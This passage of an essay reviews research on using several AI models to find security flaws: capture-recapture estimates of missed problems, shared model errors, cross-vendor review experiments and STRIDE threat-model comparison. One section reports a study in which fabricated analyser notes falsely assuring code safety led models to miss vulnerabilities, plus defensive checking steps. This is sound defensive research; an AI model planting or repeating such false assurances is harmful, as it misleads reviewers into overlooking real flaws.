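The reviewer in the previous section confirmed 64 of 100 findings, but nobody could tell whether 20 or 73 of the 100 were real. If it confirms 80% of real findings, then 73 are real when g, the share of false findings it confirms, is 20%, and 20 are real when g is 60%. Experts could tell these two cases apart by checking a random sample of findings by hand. The count would still be imprecise, because estimating g at 55% instead of 60% would raise it from 20 to 36. This method also can't show how many flaws the tools missed, since the experts label only what a tool has reported.

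### Missed problems from overlap

Biologists estimate how many animals live in an area by catching some, marking and releasing them, and counting how many marked ones turn up in a second catch. Geer (2015) explains the method with frogs in a pond in *The Undiscovered*, a column on security metrics. When two tools look for threats, each tool's list is a catch, and a threat on both lists is a recapture.

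Suppose one tool lists 20 threats to the photo service, another lists 15, and 10 are on both lists. The first tool found 10 of the second tool's 15 threats, so it seems to find about two thirds of whatever is there. If its 20 threats are two thirds of the total, the total is 30. The two lists contain 25 distinct threats, which leaves 5 that neither tool found. This is the Lincoln–Petersen estimate:

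N = n₁n₂ / m

Here n₁ and n₂ are the lengths of the lists and m is the number of shared threats. The formula fails when m is 0, and it can be biased when the lists are short. Chapman's version, (n₁+1)(n₂+1)/(m+1) − 1, corrects for this and gives 29.5 in the example. It always produces a number, but the number isn't always useful. *Context Engineering* (2026) applied it to a case in which a first reviewer had found nothing and ChatGPT, as the auditor, had found 12 problems. The result was 12, but this doesn't show that no problems remained, because Chapman's formula always returns the length of one list when the other is empty.

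With three or more lists, the team can use an estimator by the statistician Anne Chao. It needs only the number of distinct threats D, the number f₁ that are on exactly one list, and the number f₂ that are on exactly two:

N = D + f₁² / (2f₂)

If most threats are on only one list and few are on two, the tools are still finding new ones and many probably remain. When the number of lists, t, is small, a more exact version of the formula multiplies the added term by (t−1)/t. Suppose a third tool lists 11 threats to the photo service, of which six are on both earlier lists, four are on one and one is new. There are now 26 distinct threats, with f₁ = 12 and f₂ = 8. The simple formula gives 26 + 9 = 35 threats in total, and the version for three lists gives 26 + 6 = 32.

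Unlike Lincoln–Petersen, Chao's estimator partly allows for some threats being harder to find than others. *STADS* (2018), which applies it to fuzzing, treats the result as a lower bound on the total. The estimate is unbiased only if the threats that no tool found are about as hard to find as those found once. It can be too low because threats that all the tools are nearly certain to miss add nothing to f₁ or f₂.

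### Overlap estimates on security findings

Correlated tools make the estimate too low. In the previous section, two tools with correlated misses each found 70 of 100 real threats, and they shared 59.5 on average. The Lincoln–Petersen estimate from those averages is 82 threats in total. The tools together found 80.5, so the team would conclude that fewer than two threats remain, when the true average is 19.5.

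Vulnerabilities do seem to vary this much in difficulty. *QuiLL* (2025) tested several language models on publicly catalogued vulnerabilities. Nearly all the models detected and correctly explained certain vulnerabilities, while none gave correct reasoning for others.

Running the same model twice is not a substitute for using a second tool. *How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?* (2026) scanned code twice with each of many model configurations and counted the distinct underlying flaws that an external check confirmed. The best configuration found 160 in its two runs, and all the configurations together found 265. The overlap between a model's two runs ranged from 0.35 to 0.83. Even with the lowest overlap, the Lincoln–Petersen estimate from the best configuration's runs would be at most about 208, well below the 265 found by all the configurations together.

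Tools that differ on purpose cause the opposite error. The previous section described two methods with opposite strengths that each found 70 of 100 threats and together missed only 5. They share 45, which gives an estimate of 109 threats and suggests that 14 remain when only 5 do. So the best pair for finding threats also makes the remaining number look too large, though this mistake only leads to some extra searching.

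False positives also push the estimate up, often by much more. If each list in the 30-threat example gains 10 false entries, with none in common, the lists have 30 and 25 entries and still share 10, so the estimate rises from 30 to 75. If both tools had reported the same 10 false threats, the estimate would be 37.5. The team therefore has to finish triage before counting. For threats that no experiment can confirm, the estimate depends on the judgement of whoever did the triage. Correlation and false positives can also offset each other, so a believable total doesn't show that either is absent.

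Even with clean lists, someone has to decide when two entries describe the same threat. The table uses the same lists of 20 and 15 entries and varies only the number of matches.

| Entries matched | Distinct threats | Estimated total | Estimated unseen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 28 | 43 | 15 |
| 10 | 25 | 30 | 5 |
| 13 | 22 | 23 | 1 |

The team would keep looking if a strict reader found only seven matches, but stop if a lenient one found 13. Chao's estimator is also sensitive to matching, since it squares the number of threats on only one list. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) has this problem with model-generated text. Its matching method counts paraphrases as separate items, which inflates the number seen once, so the paper treats its estimate of what remains unseen as an upper bound. A security team could match the lists twice, once strictly and once leniently, and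 report both totals.

### Trials on software inspections

Software engineers have used these estimates for decades. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content* (Briand, El-Emam and colleagues, 2001) traces the idea to Mills, who in 1972 proposed planting known defects in a program before testing it. If testers find 8 of 10 planted defects and 20 real ones, the program probably has about 25 real defects. Critics objected that planted defects are much easier to find than natural ones, which makes the estimate too low. In the early 1990s, researchers at Bell Labs applied the method to inspections, in which several engineers read the same design separately and list its defects. The researchers didn't know the true number of defects, so they asked the inspectors whether the estimates seemed plausible.

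Briand and colleagues compared estimators using requirements documents with 15 to 29 known defects each. They took the defect lists of NASA software professionals who had read the documents and formed every possible team of two to six inspectors. The conditions were easier than a security team's, because there were no false positives and two people had merged duplicate entries by hand. Most estimates were still too low. With two or three inspectors, no estimator was satisfactory. Chao's estimators, which allow for some defects being harder to find than others, had the smallest typical errors but were occasionally far too high. For four or more inspectors, Briand and colleagues recommended the jackknife, which also allows for such differences.

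Briand, El Emam and Freimut (1998), in *A Comparison and Integration of Capture-Recapture Models and the Detection Profile Method*, give figures for pairs of inspectors, the case closest to a team with two tools. On four versions of the NASA documents, Lincoln–Petersen had a median error of 33% and never overestimated. It gave no estimate for 29% of the pairs. Chao's estimator had a median error of zero, but its worst estimate was about four times the true number.

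Small counts explain some of this. In *Beyond Single Bugs*, models typically found three or four of the nine flaws planted in a file. If one tool finds four flaws and another finds three, the Lincoln–Petersen estimate of the total is 12 if they share one flaw and 6 if they share two.

El-Emam and Laitenberger (1999), in *Evaluating Capture-Recapture Models with Two Inspectors*, argue that accuracy is the wrong standard for defect estimates, because the team only needs to decide whether to inspect again. Suppose inspectors find 20 of 30 defects and the estimate is 24. They appear to have found 83% when they have found 67%, but if the team requires 57%, it still correctly decides not to reinspect. In simulations of 48 situations, each with 30 defects, Chapman's version gave the best decisions and beat the common practice of never reinspecting. But the argument depends on the threshold. At 70%,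 which El-Emam and Laitenberger also used, the same estimate would wrongly let the document pass.

Naturally occurring defects may behave differently from planted ones. *Evaluation of capture recapture models* used requirements documents that students had written for a real project, and found that the estimates were too low after one inspection and too high after a second, but still useful for deciding whether to reinspect. *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research* (Petersson, Thelin and colleagues, 2004) found that most of the work had evaluated the estimators and that reports of their use in practice were lacking.

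These estimates of how many threats remain tend to be too low. If the tools are similar and the team has removed false positives and matched the entries carefully, an estimate that many threats remain is therefore a good reason to keep looking. An estimate that none remain is much weaker evidence, because two tools with the same blind spots would also produce it.

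## Experiments where the right answer was known

With an answer key, researchers can count the mistakes two models share instead of estimating them from overlap. Most such experiments use exam questions, because exams come with answers. A few use bug reports, documents with planted errors, or vulnerabilities that maintainers have already fixed.

### Whether models make the same mistakes

Kim and colleagues used data from two public leaderboards that record each model's answers to thousands of multiple-choice questions. The 60% figure in the section on agreement came from 71 models on Stanford's HELM leaderboard, where each question has three wrong options. On HuggingFace's leaderboard, with 349 models and usually nine wrong options per question, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 42% of the time on average, compared with 13% by chance. Every pair of models there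 matched more often than chance.

The chance figures assume that all wrong options are equally tempting, which is rarely true of an exam question, so the excess over chance doesn't show that the models learned their errors from the same data. For a team that compares outputs, though, the cause matters less than how often the agreed answers are wrong. Suppose two models rate findings on a four-level severity scale. Both are right on 70% of the findings, both are wrong on 10%, and only one is right on the rest. If they picked their wrong levels at random, 4.5% of the ratings they agreed on would be wrong, compared with 7.9% if their wrong levels matched 60% of the time.

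More accurate models shared more of their mistakes. In Kim and colleagues' regression, the 60% figure applies to two HELM models of average accuracy from different companies. It rises to about 74% when both models are one standard deviation more accurate than average. A team that buys the two most accurate models will therefore see fewer errors, but a larger share of those errors will probably match.

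Two models from the same company were also more likely to give the same answer when both were wrong, by 2 percentage points on HELM and 7 on HuggingFace. But company names don't reliably show which models will make the same mistakes. One model from Google and one from the software firm Writer gave the same answer on 99.9% of the HELM questions that both got wrong, and Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between the two.

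The researchers also tested having one model grade another. Each grader overstated the accuracy of weaker models because it marked a wrong answer as right whenever it had made the same mistake. It understated the accuracy of stronger models because it marked their correct answers as wrong. A weak reviewer in a security team could similarly reject a strong tool's best findings.

Kim and colleagues also had 20 models rate how well résumés fitted job descriptions, a task more like rating severity than answering exam questions is. They measured each model's error as its distance from a human rating. For models of average accuracy from different companies, the errors had a correlation of about 0.65. Some of this correlation may come from the human ratings, since an odd one makes every model look wrong in the same direction.

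Shared mistakes limit how much a majority vote can improve accuracy. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models 305 multiple-choice questions. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, answered 90.5% correctly, compared with 84.3% for a majority vote of all 15. The models averaged about 75%, and a majority vote of 15 models with that accuracy and independent errors would have reached roughly 98%. When several models failed a question, they mostly chose the same wrong option.

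Manrique and colleagues conclude that majority voting does not help. That seems too strong, because the vote beat 11 of the 15 models. It lost to the four best, but a team without an answer key doesn't know which models those are, and a vote is better than picking one at random. They also point out that at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, and infer that the models collectively have the needed knowledge. But each question had four options, so if 15 models guessed independently, at least one would be right 98.7% of the time.

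Nearly all the models failed certain questions, for several reasons. Some questions asked about a document that the prompt didn't include, and one depended on a court ruling too recent for the models to have learned. Another had a faulty answer option, "thirty percent (10%)", which several rounds of expert review had missed. Security tools can also fail together when they lack information. If the photo service's access rules are in a configuration file that nobody gave to the tools, every tool has to guess the rules, no matter who made it.

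Models can also agree closely when the answer is a matter of judgement. Cohn, Fonteles and colleagues (2026), in *Agreement Is Not Validity*, gave models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic 100 excerpts from maths tutoring sessions and asked why the pupil had gone wrong. Two researchers had labelled the excerpts separately and then settled their 29 disagreements without seeing the models' labels. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.76 to 0.78 between pairs of models but only 0.52 to 0.60 between each model and the researchers. The models too often attributed a mistake to a gap in the pupil's understanding of the concept, even when the dialogue gave too little evidence for any diagnosis.

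This result has two weaknesses. All three models received the same rulebook and 17 worked examples, which would make their labels more alike. The researchers' own agreement was only 0.59 before they discussed the excerpts, so the reference labels are open to dispute. Similarly, when a security team has several models rate severity by one written standard, the models may agree on a reading that the team's own experts would reject.

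### Labelling bug reports

Two models can also differ so much in how readily they answer yes that comparing their answers mostly measures that difference. In *Evaluating Large Language Models for Security Bug Report Prediction*, Soltaniani, Razzaq and Ghafari (2026) gave two 2025 models, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, the same prompt and asked which bug reports from five open-source projects described security problems. Averaged over the projects, GPT found 23% of the security reports and Gemini found 74%. Of the reports GPT flagged, 26% were about security, compared with 22% for Gemini.

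The largest test set came from Chromium, the open-source project behind Google's Chrome browser. It contained 20,970 reports, of which 437 concerned security. Based on the published rates, GPT flagged about 1,800 reports and Gemini about 4,300. About 8% of GPT's flags were correct, compared with about 9% of Gemini's, and GPT missed two thirds of the security reports. Someone who saw only the two lists might still think GPT was the more careful tool because it flagged fewer reports.

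The overlap between the two lists could not have exceeded about 0.4, however similar the models' reasoning was, because one list was much longer than the other. How a team combined the lists would also matter a great deal. If it acted only on reports that both models flagged, it would find at most 32% of Chromium's security reports, because GPT found only 32%. Acting on reports that either model flagged would raise that to at least 91%, but the team would have to read at least 4,300 reports.

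When the two models disagree, Gemini's answer deserves more weight. By Bayes' rule, a flag from either model raises the odds that a Chromium report concerns security by a similar factor, about 4 for GPT and nearly 5 for Gemini. But if Gemini doesn't flag a report, the odds fall to about a ninth of what they were, whereas if GPT doesn't, they fall only to about three quarters.

Soltaniani and colleagues also trained DistilBERT, a small and much older type of language model, on each project's earlier reports. On Chromium, where it had 371 past security reports to learn from, it found 74% of the security reports, and 83% of its flags were right. On the other four projects, which had between 24 and 82, it found only 19% to 39%. For a project with a long labelled history, a small model trained on that history may be a more useful second tool than another large one, because it has learned what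 that project counts as a security problem.

### A defect that one model always missed

Repeated runs help to show whether a model misses a defect consistently or only by chance. Calboreanu (2026), in *Iterative Audit Convergence in LLM-Managed Multi-Agent Systems*, wrote a 114-line specification for an invented system of AI agents and seeded it with five defects. These were inconsistencies rather than security flaws, such as two files that gave different names to the same data field. Models from four companies each checked the specification three times with the same checklist.

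| Model | Runs that found all five | Defects missed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 3 of 3 | None |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3 of 3 | None |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2 of 3 | The field-name mismatch, once |
| Grok 4.3 | 0 of 3 | An outdated reference, every time |

Grok missed the outdated reference in all three of its runs, while the other three models found it in all nine of theirs. Grok would probably have missed it again on a fourth run, but almost any other model would have found it. Claude's miss was different, because running Claude again was enough to correct it. A team that runs each tool only once can't tell whether a repeat run would fix a miss or whether it needs a different model.

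Calboreanu counts the result as direct evidence against shared blind spots, at least on this specification, because the four models together found every defect. But the test was too easy to support much of a conclusion, since two of the models each found every defect alone and the panel could add nothing to their results. A shared blind spot could have shown up only on a defect that most of the models missed, and none of the five defects was that hard. The panel's practical benefit was to protect a user who might otherwise have relied on Grok alone.

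### Song's experiment with 900 reviews

*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) tested whether a reviewing model from another company finds errors that the original model overlooks. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 30 documents in Korean, ten each of Python code, technical tutorials and scripts for talks. In separate sessions, the same model planted 150 errors, five per document. Each document received a factual error, a contradiction, a failure to allow for the conditions of use, a gap in recoverability and a missing function. Some of these resemble security flaws, but Song did not choose them for that reason.

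Song compared ten ways of reviewing the documents and ran each three times on every document, for a total of 900 sessions. In four of the ten ways, Claude reviewed its own work, for instance in the conversation that had produced it or in a fresh session that contained only the document. In the other six, the reviewer was GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro or Gemini 2.5 Flash, with or without the request that had led to the document. A program then matched the reviewers' findings to the planted errors.

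No single review did well. Claude in a fresh session found 27% of the planted errors on average, and GPT-5.4 found 38% to 40%. Only about three in ten of their findings matched a planted error. On F1, a score that combines these two measures, GPT-5.4 was ahead of Claude by about 4 points, but the difference was not statistically significant. Of the nine other methods, only asking Claude to look again in the same conversation differed significantly from a fresh Claude session, and it did worse.

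The main result concerns pairs of reviews in which each reviewer saw only the document. One session failed, so Song could compare the mixed pair with two GPT-5.4 reviews on only 29 documents.

| Reviews | Errors found, 30 documents | Errors found, 29 documents |
|---|---|---|
| Claude once | 56 of 150 | – |
| GPT-5.4 once | 64 of 150 | – |
| Claude twice | 64 of 150 | – |
| Claude and GPT-5.4 | 85 of 150 | 82 of 145 |
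| GPT-5.4 twice | – | 76 of 145 |

One Claude review and one GPT-5.4 review together found 56.7% of the errors, compared with 42.7% for two Claude reviews. The 14-point difference was significant (95% confidence interval, 7 to 22 points). The first Claude review found 56 errors, to which the second Claude review added only eight and the GPT-5.4 review added 29.

A second model may help because it is a better reviewer rather than because it is different. A single GPT-5.4 review found as many errors as two Claude reviews. Two GPT-5.4 reviews came within six errors of the mixed pair, and that gap was not significant. Song says the experiment doesn't separate the two explanations. The weakest outside reviewer, Gemini 2.5 Flash, scored no higher than a fresh Claude session, so using another company's model was not enough by itself.

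The two models in the mixed pair also missed many of the same errors. Of the 150 errors, Claude missed 94 and GPT-5.4 missed 86. If their misses had been independent, both models would have missed about 54 of the same errors (94 × 86 / 150). They both missed 65, and the correlation between their misses was about 0.31. The overlap between the errors they found was 0.41, low enough to suggest that the two models were looking at quite different things, yet both missed 43% of the errors.

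Because the true total is known, the experiment also tests the Lincoln–Petersen estimate from the previous section. Claude found 56 errors, GPT-5.4 found 64, and both found 35, so the estimated total is 56 × 64 / 35, or about 102. The reviewers had found 85, so a team would conclude that 17 remained, when 65 did. When Song added a review by Gemini 2.5 Pro, the number of errors found rose only from 85 to 87, so a third reviewer would have given little warning that so many remained.

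The benefit of an outside reviewer seems to depend on the material. On the tutorials, all six outside set-ups scored higher than all four Claude ones. On code, Claude in a fresh session scored higher than any outside reviewer, mainly because fewer of its findings were wrong. Song suggests this is because Claude understands the patterns in its own code, but did not test this explanation or the difference itself. If the same is true of security work, a second vendor may help more with a written design than with source code.

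Outside reviewers also made false reports because of gaps in their own knowledge. These made up about 9% of their false positives by an automatic keyword count, and most denied that some feature or tool from the first model's company existed. On the photo service, a reviewer might object to an image library function that was added after the reviewer's training. Severity labels did little to distinguish correct findings from false ones. The outside reviewers rated 70% of their correct findings Major or Critical, but also 55% of their false ones.

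### How far to trust Song's result

Several features of the experiment could have exaggerated the mixed pair's advantage. The matching program compared words in each finding with words in the Korean answer key. In the main comparison, 20 of Claude's 30 reviews were in English, while the other reviewers wrote mostly in Korean, so the program may have given Claude too little credit. It could also give too much credit, because a finding that cited the right line counted as a match even if it described a different problem. Song did not check the matches by hand.

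Results varied widely from run to run. Claude's three fresh-session runs found 56, 37 and 29 errors. Depending on which runs Song paired, the mixed pair found between 45% and 57% of the errors, and two Claude reviews found between 30% and 43%. The mixed pair still leads when the middles of these ranges are compared, but the published figure of 56.7% is at the top of its range.

The records of the Claude reviews are also weaker than those of the outside reviews. Another Claude session copied the reviews into files, and no raw output survives. Song dropped one run because 92% of its findings appeared word for word in the script that wrote the files, and describes the rest as unverified. Among the outside reviewers, GPT-5.4 ran in a program that could read files in its working folder. Nobody knows which folder that was, so GPT-5.4 may have had access to the answer key, although none of its findings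 mentions it.

Song is the paper's only author and used Claude Code to help with both the analysis and the text, but discloses these problems, including errors in the paper's first version. Song also looked for the same effect in older public data on models that checked other models' answers. There the mixed pair found 0.5 percentage points more errors than two reviews by the same model, which is indistinguishable from no difference. The older test used different models and a different task, so it neither confirms nor refutes the main result.

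The part of the paper closest to security work had no answer key. Three models audited two C libraries, each from the viewpoint of an attacker, a defender and a software architect. Findings from different models with the same viewpoint had an average overlap of 0.15, compared with 0.23 for one model with different viewpoints. The overlap between models was lowest for the architect's view, at 0.075. The low overlap could mean that the models complement each other well or that most of their findings were false, and Song did not check which findings were real. One model also reported nothing about the smaller library from two of the three viewpoints, and nobody established whether it had found the code sound or had failed.

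### Reviewers that see another tool's evidence

Unlike Song's reviewers, who worked without seeing each other's findings, the second model in second-model review sees the first model's findings. An experiment on real vulnerabilities suggests that the second model treats reassuring statements differently from alarming ones.

Liu and Gao (2026), in *Trusting the Tool*, used a public collection of C and C++ functions that pairs each vulnerable function with its maintainers' fixed version. They wrote a static analyser, a program that examines code without running it, to produce notes about each function. A model was given these notes and had to decide whether the function was vulnerable. Some notes were true, and others were fabricated. The fabricated notes included false assurances that a vulnerable function contained the check it lacked, one of which cited a line containing only `return -1;`.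 They also included false alarms that a repaired function still lacked a check. The model could detect either kind by reading the function.

False assurances did more harm than false alarms. A model called deepseek-chat recognised 75% of 83 vulnerable functions when given true notes, but only 64% when given false assurances about the same operations. False alarms were intended to make the model less accurate on repaired functions, but it correctly cleared 79% of 67 such functions with false alarms and 67% with true notes. Its answers suggest that this difference arose because the model usually looked for a check that was reported missing and found it, but often repeated as fact a claim that a check was present and moved on. It disputed at least 80% of the false alarms and at least 28% of the false assurances.

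A model that calls nearly everything vulnerable can hardly be swayed by an alarm, so accuracy alone would give a distorted picture of how much it relies on the notes. Liu and Gao therefore measured how far each kind of false note moved the verdicts towards its own claim:

assurance shift = P(safe | false assurance) − P(safe | true notes)

alarm shift = P(vulnerable | false alarm) − P(vulnerable | true notes)

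They computed the assurance shift on vulnerable functions and the alarm shift on repaired ones. Before running seven more models, they predicted in writing that the assurance shift would be larger. It averaged 0.11, while the alarm shift averaged −0.06, meaning that false alarms moved verdicts away from "vulnerable". The difference was 0.16 (after rounding), with a 95% confidence interval of 0.10 to 0.24. Four of the seven models recognised significantly fewer vulnerable functions under false assurances, with drops of 13 to 19 points. Kimi K2.6 was an exception and called most functions vulnerable whatever the notes said.

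Part of the loss may have occurred because the false assurances replaced true warnings about the same operations, so the model lost a useful hint as well as gaining a misleading one. The missing warnings probably don't account for all of the loss, because showing a model every true note raised its accuracy by only about 2 points, which was not significant.

In a separate test, Liu and Gao gave deepseek-chat the notes and asked only whether the code supported each claim. The model usually detected the false assurances.

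| Claim in the note | Confirmed | Refuted | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| True assurance | 90% | 2% | 8% |
| False assurance | 10% | 76% | 14% |
| True warning | 31% | 45% | 24% |
| False warning | 6% | 79% | 15% |

The model refuted false assurances nearly as often as false warnings. But it also refuted 45% of the true warnings, which a team would lose if it tried to remove false positives by deleting every warning the model refuted. By Bayes' rule, a confirmation from this model would multiply the odds that a warning is true by about 5, while a refutation would only reduce them to a little over half their previous value. These figures don't carry over directly to findings, because a true warning here means only that the function doesn't guarantee something, such as a limit on an index. The code that calls the function may guarantee it.

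For the photo service, this suggests that a reviewer will examine fairly closely the claim that the upload program doesn't check file names. If the first model's report also includes the claim that an earlier step checks every user's access rights, the reviewer may accept it and overlook the missing access check. This is an extrapolation, because Liu and Gao tested notes from a static analyser, not from another language model. They also showed each function on its own, so a model couldn't follow the data elsewhere in the program.

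Telling the model to be sceptical did not reliably help. The most promising instruction presented each assurance as a claim to verify. It raised detection under false assurances from 64% to 82% on the functions where Liu and Gao first tried it, but only from 38% to 45% on new functions, a gain that could have been chance. Having the model reach its own verdict before it saw the notes also did little to counter false assurances.

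A separate checking step worked better. One model call checked each note against the code, and a second call judged the function with the refuted notes listed as contradicted. For deepseek-chat, this raised detection under false assurances from 54% to 66% on functions that Liu and Gao had set aside for a final test. For a second model, qwen-plus, detection rose from 78% to 84%, but the gain was not significant. Listing the refuted notes seemed to matter, because removing them in an earlier trial had helped only half as much. A team could likewise have the reviewer check every reassuring statement in a first model's report before judging the findings.

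### Planted errors and real flaws

Song could count the 65 shared misses only because Claude had recorded all 150 errors as it planted them. Planting errors also allows a fair comparison between reviewers, provided the errors aren't unusually easy for one of them, but it is much less informative about how many real flaws a tool would find.

Calboreanu's work is rare in comparing planted and naturally occurring defects of the same kind. In the 114-line specification, the models found the planted field-name mismatch in 11 of 12 runs. Claude agents also audited the 7,152 lines of instructions in the real system that the specification imitated, over nine rounds with fixes between rounds. They found one mismatch of the same kind only in the eighth round, the third in which they had all the files. Defects are easier to find in a short text that has many of them, and the specification had 44 known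 defects per thousand lines, compared with about 7 in the real documents.

Planted errors aren't always easy to find, as the low scores in Song's experiment show, but whoever plants them chooses the mix. Song used equal numbers of all five types. GPT-5.4 found 58% of the factual errors but only 21% of the missing functions, and Claude found 48% and 19%. Both models would have scored much lower on a set with more missing functions. The photo service's missing access check probably has more in common with a missing function than with a factual error.

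In Song's experiment, Claude wrote the documents, planted the errors and served as one of the reviewers. It might recognise the sort of error it tends to invent, or it might overlook a mistake that looks natural to it, and the results don't show which. The answer key also left out any errors Claude made by accident while writing. If a reviewer found one, the program counted it as a false positive, so the reviewers' true precision was probably higher than the published figures.

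Real vulnerabilities from public collections avoid some of these problems but have others. A model may have seen the vulnerable function and its repair during training, as Liu and Gao acknowledge of their own data. These collections also contain only flaws that somebody has found. If some flaws are too hard for every existing tool and human reader to find, they will be missing from the collection, and any estimate of shared misses based on it will be too low.

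A security team can still learn something by planting flaws in a copy of its own code. On the photo service, an engineer could remove 20 access checks from different parts of the program and run both tools. Suppose each tool misses eight of the 20. If their misses were independent, both tools would miss about three of the same flaws. If they share five misses, the team can't conclude much, because independent tools would share at least that many about 11% of the time. Independent tools would share six or more less than 2% of the time, so that result would be fair evidence that the tools have a common blind spot for missing access checks. The test wouldn't show how the tools do on malformed pictures, which would require planting different flaws.

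## Comparing threat models written by different models

Song's reviewers all searched the same documents for the same planted errors, so a program could match their findings to an answer key. Two threat models of the same system are rarely as easy to match. One may include a single threat that attackers could steal photos, while the other lists four ways to do it, and someone has to decide whether that counts as one match, four or none.

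### From a description to a list of threats

STRIDE GPT, an open-source tool, sends a description of a system to whichever language model the user picks. The user first states what kind of application it is, how people log in, whether it faces the internet and whether it handles sensitive data. The tool can then draft a data flow diagram, which shows the system's people, programs and data stores and the data that passes between them. If the user confirms the diagram, the tool includes it in later prompts as the authoritative picture of the system. The model returns a list of threats based on STRIDE. It can also produce mitigations, risk scores and attack trees, which break an attacker's goal into steps. The tool can instead work from source code, in which case it plans which subsystems to examine, reads each one and combines the results.

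Older tools wrote much of a threat model by rule. In *On the usefulness of LLM-generated threat descriptions*, Verreydt, Van Landuyt and colleagues reproduce a table from Shostack's 2014 book. It assigns two STRIDE threat types to an outside user, six to a program, and three each to a data flow and a data store. For the photo service, a diagram with one user, the upload program, the photo store and two flows between them gives 2 + 6 + 3 + 6 = 17 entries, such as "User can be spoofed". A language model can add how the attack would work. In one of their examples, an attacker gets past facial recognition by showing it a photograph of the real user. Two models are most likely to differ in this added detail.

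The number of threats may depend more on the tool than on the system. *Beyond the Mandate* (2026) ran STRIDE GPT on five architectures of a payment system and got 24 entries each for four of them. *ThreatForest* (2026), which describes a group of AI agents that write threat models from source code, reports 12 threats for each of seven applications, from a chatbot to a car factory. Lists of equal length are therefore not evidence that two models found the same amount of danger.

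### Matching two lists by hand

The team first chooses one name for each part of the real system, because one model may write "media service" where the other writes "upload program" and "image library". A name that fits no part may refer to something the model invented. The team then matches entries across the two threat models and sorts them into shared, unique and contradictory ones.

Suppose two models produce these lists for the photo service.

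| STRIDE type | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Someone guesses a user's weak password | Someone steals the cookie that keeps a user logged in |
| Tampering | An upload named `../../settings` overwrites the service's files | A user edits another person's album by changing the album number in a request |
| Repudiation | A user deletes a shared album and denies it | – |
| Information disclosure | A friend forwards an album link to a stranger | A friend forwards an album link to a stranger |
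| Denial of service | A user fills the photo store with huge uploads | A small file unpacks into an enormous picture and crashes the image library |
| Elevation of privilege | A malformed picture makes the image library run an attacker's code | A user makes themselves an administrator by editing their own profile |

If the team matches by STRIDE type, the lists share five of six types, an overlap of 0.83. If it matches by attack path, meaning the route an attacker would take, they share only one of ten distinct attacks, the forwarded link, for an overlap of 0.1. If it matches by component, they share four of seven (the login, albums, links and image library), for an overlap of 0.57.

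The high figure mostly shows that both models followed the checklist. A model asked for threats of all six types will usually list some of each, even if it knows little about photo services. A single type can also include attacks that need different defences. Limiting password guesses does not stop an attacker who has stolen a cookie, so a team that counted the two spoofing entries as one might defend against only one of them.

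A reasonable rule is to match two entries if one fix would stop both attacks. "Forwarded album link" and "unauthorised sharing of album addresses" would match because expiring links would limit both. A broad entry such as "attackers could steal photos" could not be matched until someone worked out which attack it referred to.

By this rule, the example has one shared threat, five that only Model A reported and four that only Model B reported. If the nine unshared threats are real, they are the main benefit of the comparison, because a team using one model would have seen only about half of them.

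Suppose Model B also writes that file names are harmless because the server renames every upload. That contradicts Model A's path traversal attack, which works only if the server keeps the original name. According to the description, the server does keep it, so the team can reject Model B's claim. When the description doesn't cover a disagreement, someone who knows the system has to decide.

### Letting software do the matching

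Comparing two lists of 24 entries by hand can take up to 576 comparisons, so researchers often use software. A common method turns each entry into a list of numbers, called an embedding, that represents its meaning. For two embeddings a and b, the similarity is the cosine of the angle between them:

similarity = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

Cosine similarity is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction. *AegisShield* (2025) compared threats identified by an AI tool with threats identified by experts in 15 case studies, and treated a similarity of at least 0.7 as high. The threats that met this threshold had an average similarity of only 0.724 to 0.766, so a slightly stricter threshold would probably have removed many of them.

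Similar wording is also weak evidence that two texts describe the same attack. *ThreatForest* used embeddings to match the steps of its attack trees to MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' techniques. With a threshold of 0.3, the software found a match for all but two of 1,685 steps, but a panel of language models judged only 29% of those matches defensible. In one case, the software matched an insider's existing access to a database with a technique for running code on cloud services. Matching two threat lists is a slightly different task, but the software could easily make the same mistake with the password and the cookie.

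A language model with written rules can make finer distinctions. *Beyond the Mandate* studied the Agent Payments Protocol, which lets AI agents pay for things on a user's behalf. The researchers had built a catalogue of 48 threats with a different framework and wanted to know how many of them STRIDE GPT would find. They ran the tool with GPT-5.3 and had GPT-5.5 compare each catalogue threat with all 124 entries in the tool's output. A full match had to cover the component, the attack, its effect and the relevant conditions. A partial match covered the core of the threat but missed some detail specific to the protocol. Several entries together could match one threat.

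GPT-5.5 found a full or partial match for 32 of the 48 threats. The researchers checked those 32 judgements and changed one. Two outside annotators classified the other 16 threats as valid, duplicate or unsupported. In three of the catalogue's five groups, which together contain 32 threats, STRIDE GPT's entries covered 44% of the threats when only full matches counted and 72% when partial matches counted too.

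The catalogue and the tool used the same definitions of the protocol's stages and security properties, which the researchers acknowledge may have increased the agreement. They also ran the tool only once per architecture, so some of the unmatched threats might have appeared in a second run.

### Five models and six 5G threats

When every model classifies the same threats, nobody has to match entries, and shared errors are easier to see. In *LLMs' Suitability for Network Security*, AbdulGhaffar and Matrawy (2025) asked five models to assign STRIDE types to six threats to 5G mobile networks. The models, all now old, were GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok-2 and Perplexity's Sonar. Each answered with and without worked examples, and with and without internet search. With six threats and six types, each set of answers contained 36 yes-or-no decisions.

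Average accuracy was 63% with the plain prompt and 71% with examples and search, but a model that assigned no labels would have been right 61% of the time, because the reference answers assign only 14 of the 36 possible labels. Those answers come from an earlier study that Matrawy co-wrote.

The models often differed from the reference in the same way. In one threat, an attacker impersonates the part of the network that manages phones' access. All five models called this spoofing under all four prompts. The reference lists only information disclosure, because the attacker ends up with the user's data. AbdulGhaffar and Matrawy suggest that the models labeled the threat from the viewpoint of the impersonated component, while the reference used the user's. Many analysts would accept the models' label, since spoofing means pretending to be something else. The researchers also note that their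 reference labels may not be the only valid ones.

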